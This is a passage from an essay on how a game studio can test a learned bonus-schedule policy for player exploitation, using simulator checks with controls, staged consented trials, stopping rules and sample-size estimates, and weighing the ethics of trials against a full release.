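The studio first tests the simulator. To validate a simulator, Balog and Zhai list, among other methods, automated tests of whether it behaves as expected in specific scenarios. A planted schedule is one such test. In the two-squares task, two very different schedules each got people to pick the target about 70% of the time. The studio can give its simulated players the same task, or a version with two equally hard puzzle modes that each award 25 bonuses over 100 rounds. If the simulated players choose the target only 55% of the time, they lack something that makes people steerable, and finding no exploitation by the bonus policy would be weak evidence that it doesn't exploit people.

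The test should also include a harmless schedule, with the 25 bonuses for each mode placed at random. A simulator that responds strongly to everything would pass the first half of the test but fail this half. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. The 70% figure comes from a laboratory task, so the puzzle version is only a rough guide until someone tries it on people. Neither half covers the decision to stop playing, and no schedule with a known effect on that decision in people is available.

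Next, the studio runs the learned policy and a neutral one on several kinds of user model, such as a simple reward learner, a network fitted to logs, a model that can recognise patterns and a language model. For the language model, negative controls can show whether the policy changed who the model is simulating. Suppose the four models estimate that the learned policy adds 1, 2, 3 and 14 minutes of play beyond what the player had planned. The average is 5 minutes, but the studio still has to rule out the 14-minute estimate.

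The studio then adds simulated players who chase losses, players who struggle to stop after a near miss, and players who get worse at stopping when tired. It gives them histories copied from real players so that the policy can recognise them, and reports the results for each type separately. If the policy seriously harms any of these simulated players, the studio has reason to change it rather than test whether it harms real people too.

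Only a policy that passes these steps goes to a trial. The studio first writes down the simulator's predictions, so that the trial also tests the simulator. It recruits adults, tells them that the study compares bonus schedules and that one schedule may make it harder to stop playing, and randomly assigns them to the learned or the neutral schedule for four weeks. They play without spending money. Each evening they say how long they intend to play, and the next day they say whether they are glad they played as long as they did. If time played beyond the plan has a standard deviation of 30 minutes across people, the trial needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute difference between the groups. A correction based on the simulator, with a gain of 14%, would reduce that to about 124.

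The stopping rules have to be set before the trial starts. For example, anyone who plays for more than an hour beyond their plan on three nights moves to the neutral schedule. Someone outside the product team checks the results each week and ends the trial if the group on the learned policy is clearly doing worse. Checking four times at the usual 5% significance level raises the chance of stopping a harmless policy to about 13%. That is acceptable in a trial of a game's bonuses, because the checks also allow a harmful policy to be stopped early.

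A trial of this size will provide little evidence about rare harm. If 2% of players are vulnerable, the learned group will include about three of them, and there is a 6% chance that it includes none. The studio should therefore release the policy gradually and keep a random group of players on neutral bonuses. It can then compare refunds, limits, late-night play and complaints between the groups, and audit the logs for signs of steering. Complaints alone would miss people who blame themselves for playing too long. The studio should decide in advance what difference between the groups would lead it to withdraw the policy.

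### A few volunteers or every player

The trial deliberately exposes people to a policy that may exploit them, and consent only partly answers this objection. Participants who know that a schedule may make it hard to stop could be on their guard, so the trial might underestimate the harm. If the studio hides the purpose, participants haven't fully agreed to the risk. Meshi and colleagues had participants sign a consent form and let them end a conversation at any time, but the task instructions didn't mention that some recommenders were bad. That omission seems acceptable when the risk is a few annoying minutes with a shopping assistant, but it is harder to justify when the risk is a month of lost sleep.

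Excluding people with gambling problems from a trial protects them, but it also removes the people the studio most needs to learn about. Similarly, a trial of adults can't show that a game is safe for twelve-year-olds.

But releasing the policy on simulated evidence alone also exposes people to it, in far larger numbers and without asking them. Suppose a game has a million players and the learned policy keeps people playing 10 minutes a day longer than they want. The trial exposes about 140 of them for at most four weeks and has an 80% chance of detecting the problem. Releasing the policy exposes all one million, and nobody asks them how long they meant to play. If the only choice is between a careful trial and an immediate release, the case for the trial is strong.

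But a new medicine may be worth some risk to volunteers because patients need it, and nobody needs a bonus schedule that raises next-day returns. If the simulated tests give good reason to suspect exploitation, the studio can keep the neutral schedule and harm no one. A trial is easiest to defend when those tests have found nothing serious and the policy offers players something, such as a game that suits them better.

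If the policy is already running, researchers can randomly choose some players, with their agreement, and either remove the policy for them or let them set limits on their own play. The social media experiment with time limits used this design. Such a trial exposes nobody to anything new, and the people in it may benefit. It comes too late to prevent the first harm, but regulators and outside researchers can use it to get evidence from people without creating the exploitation they are looking for.
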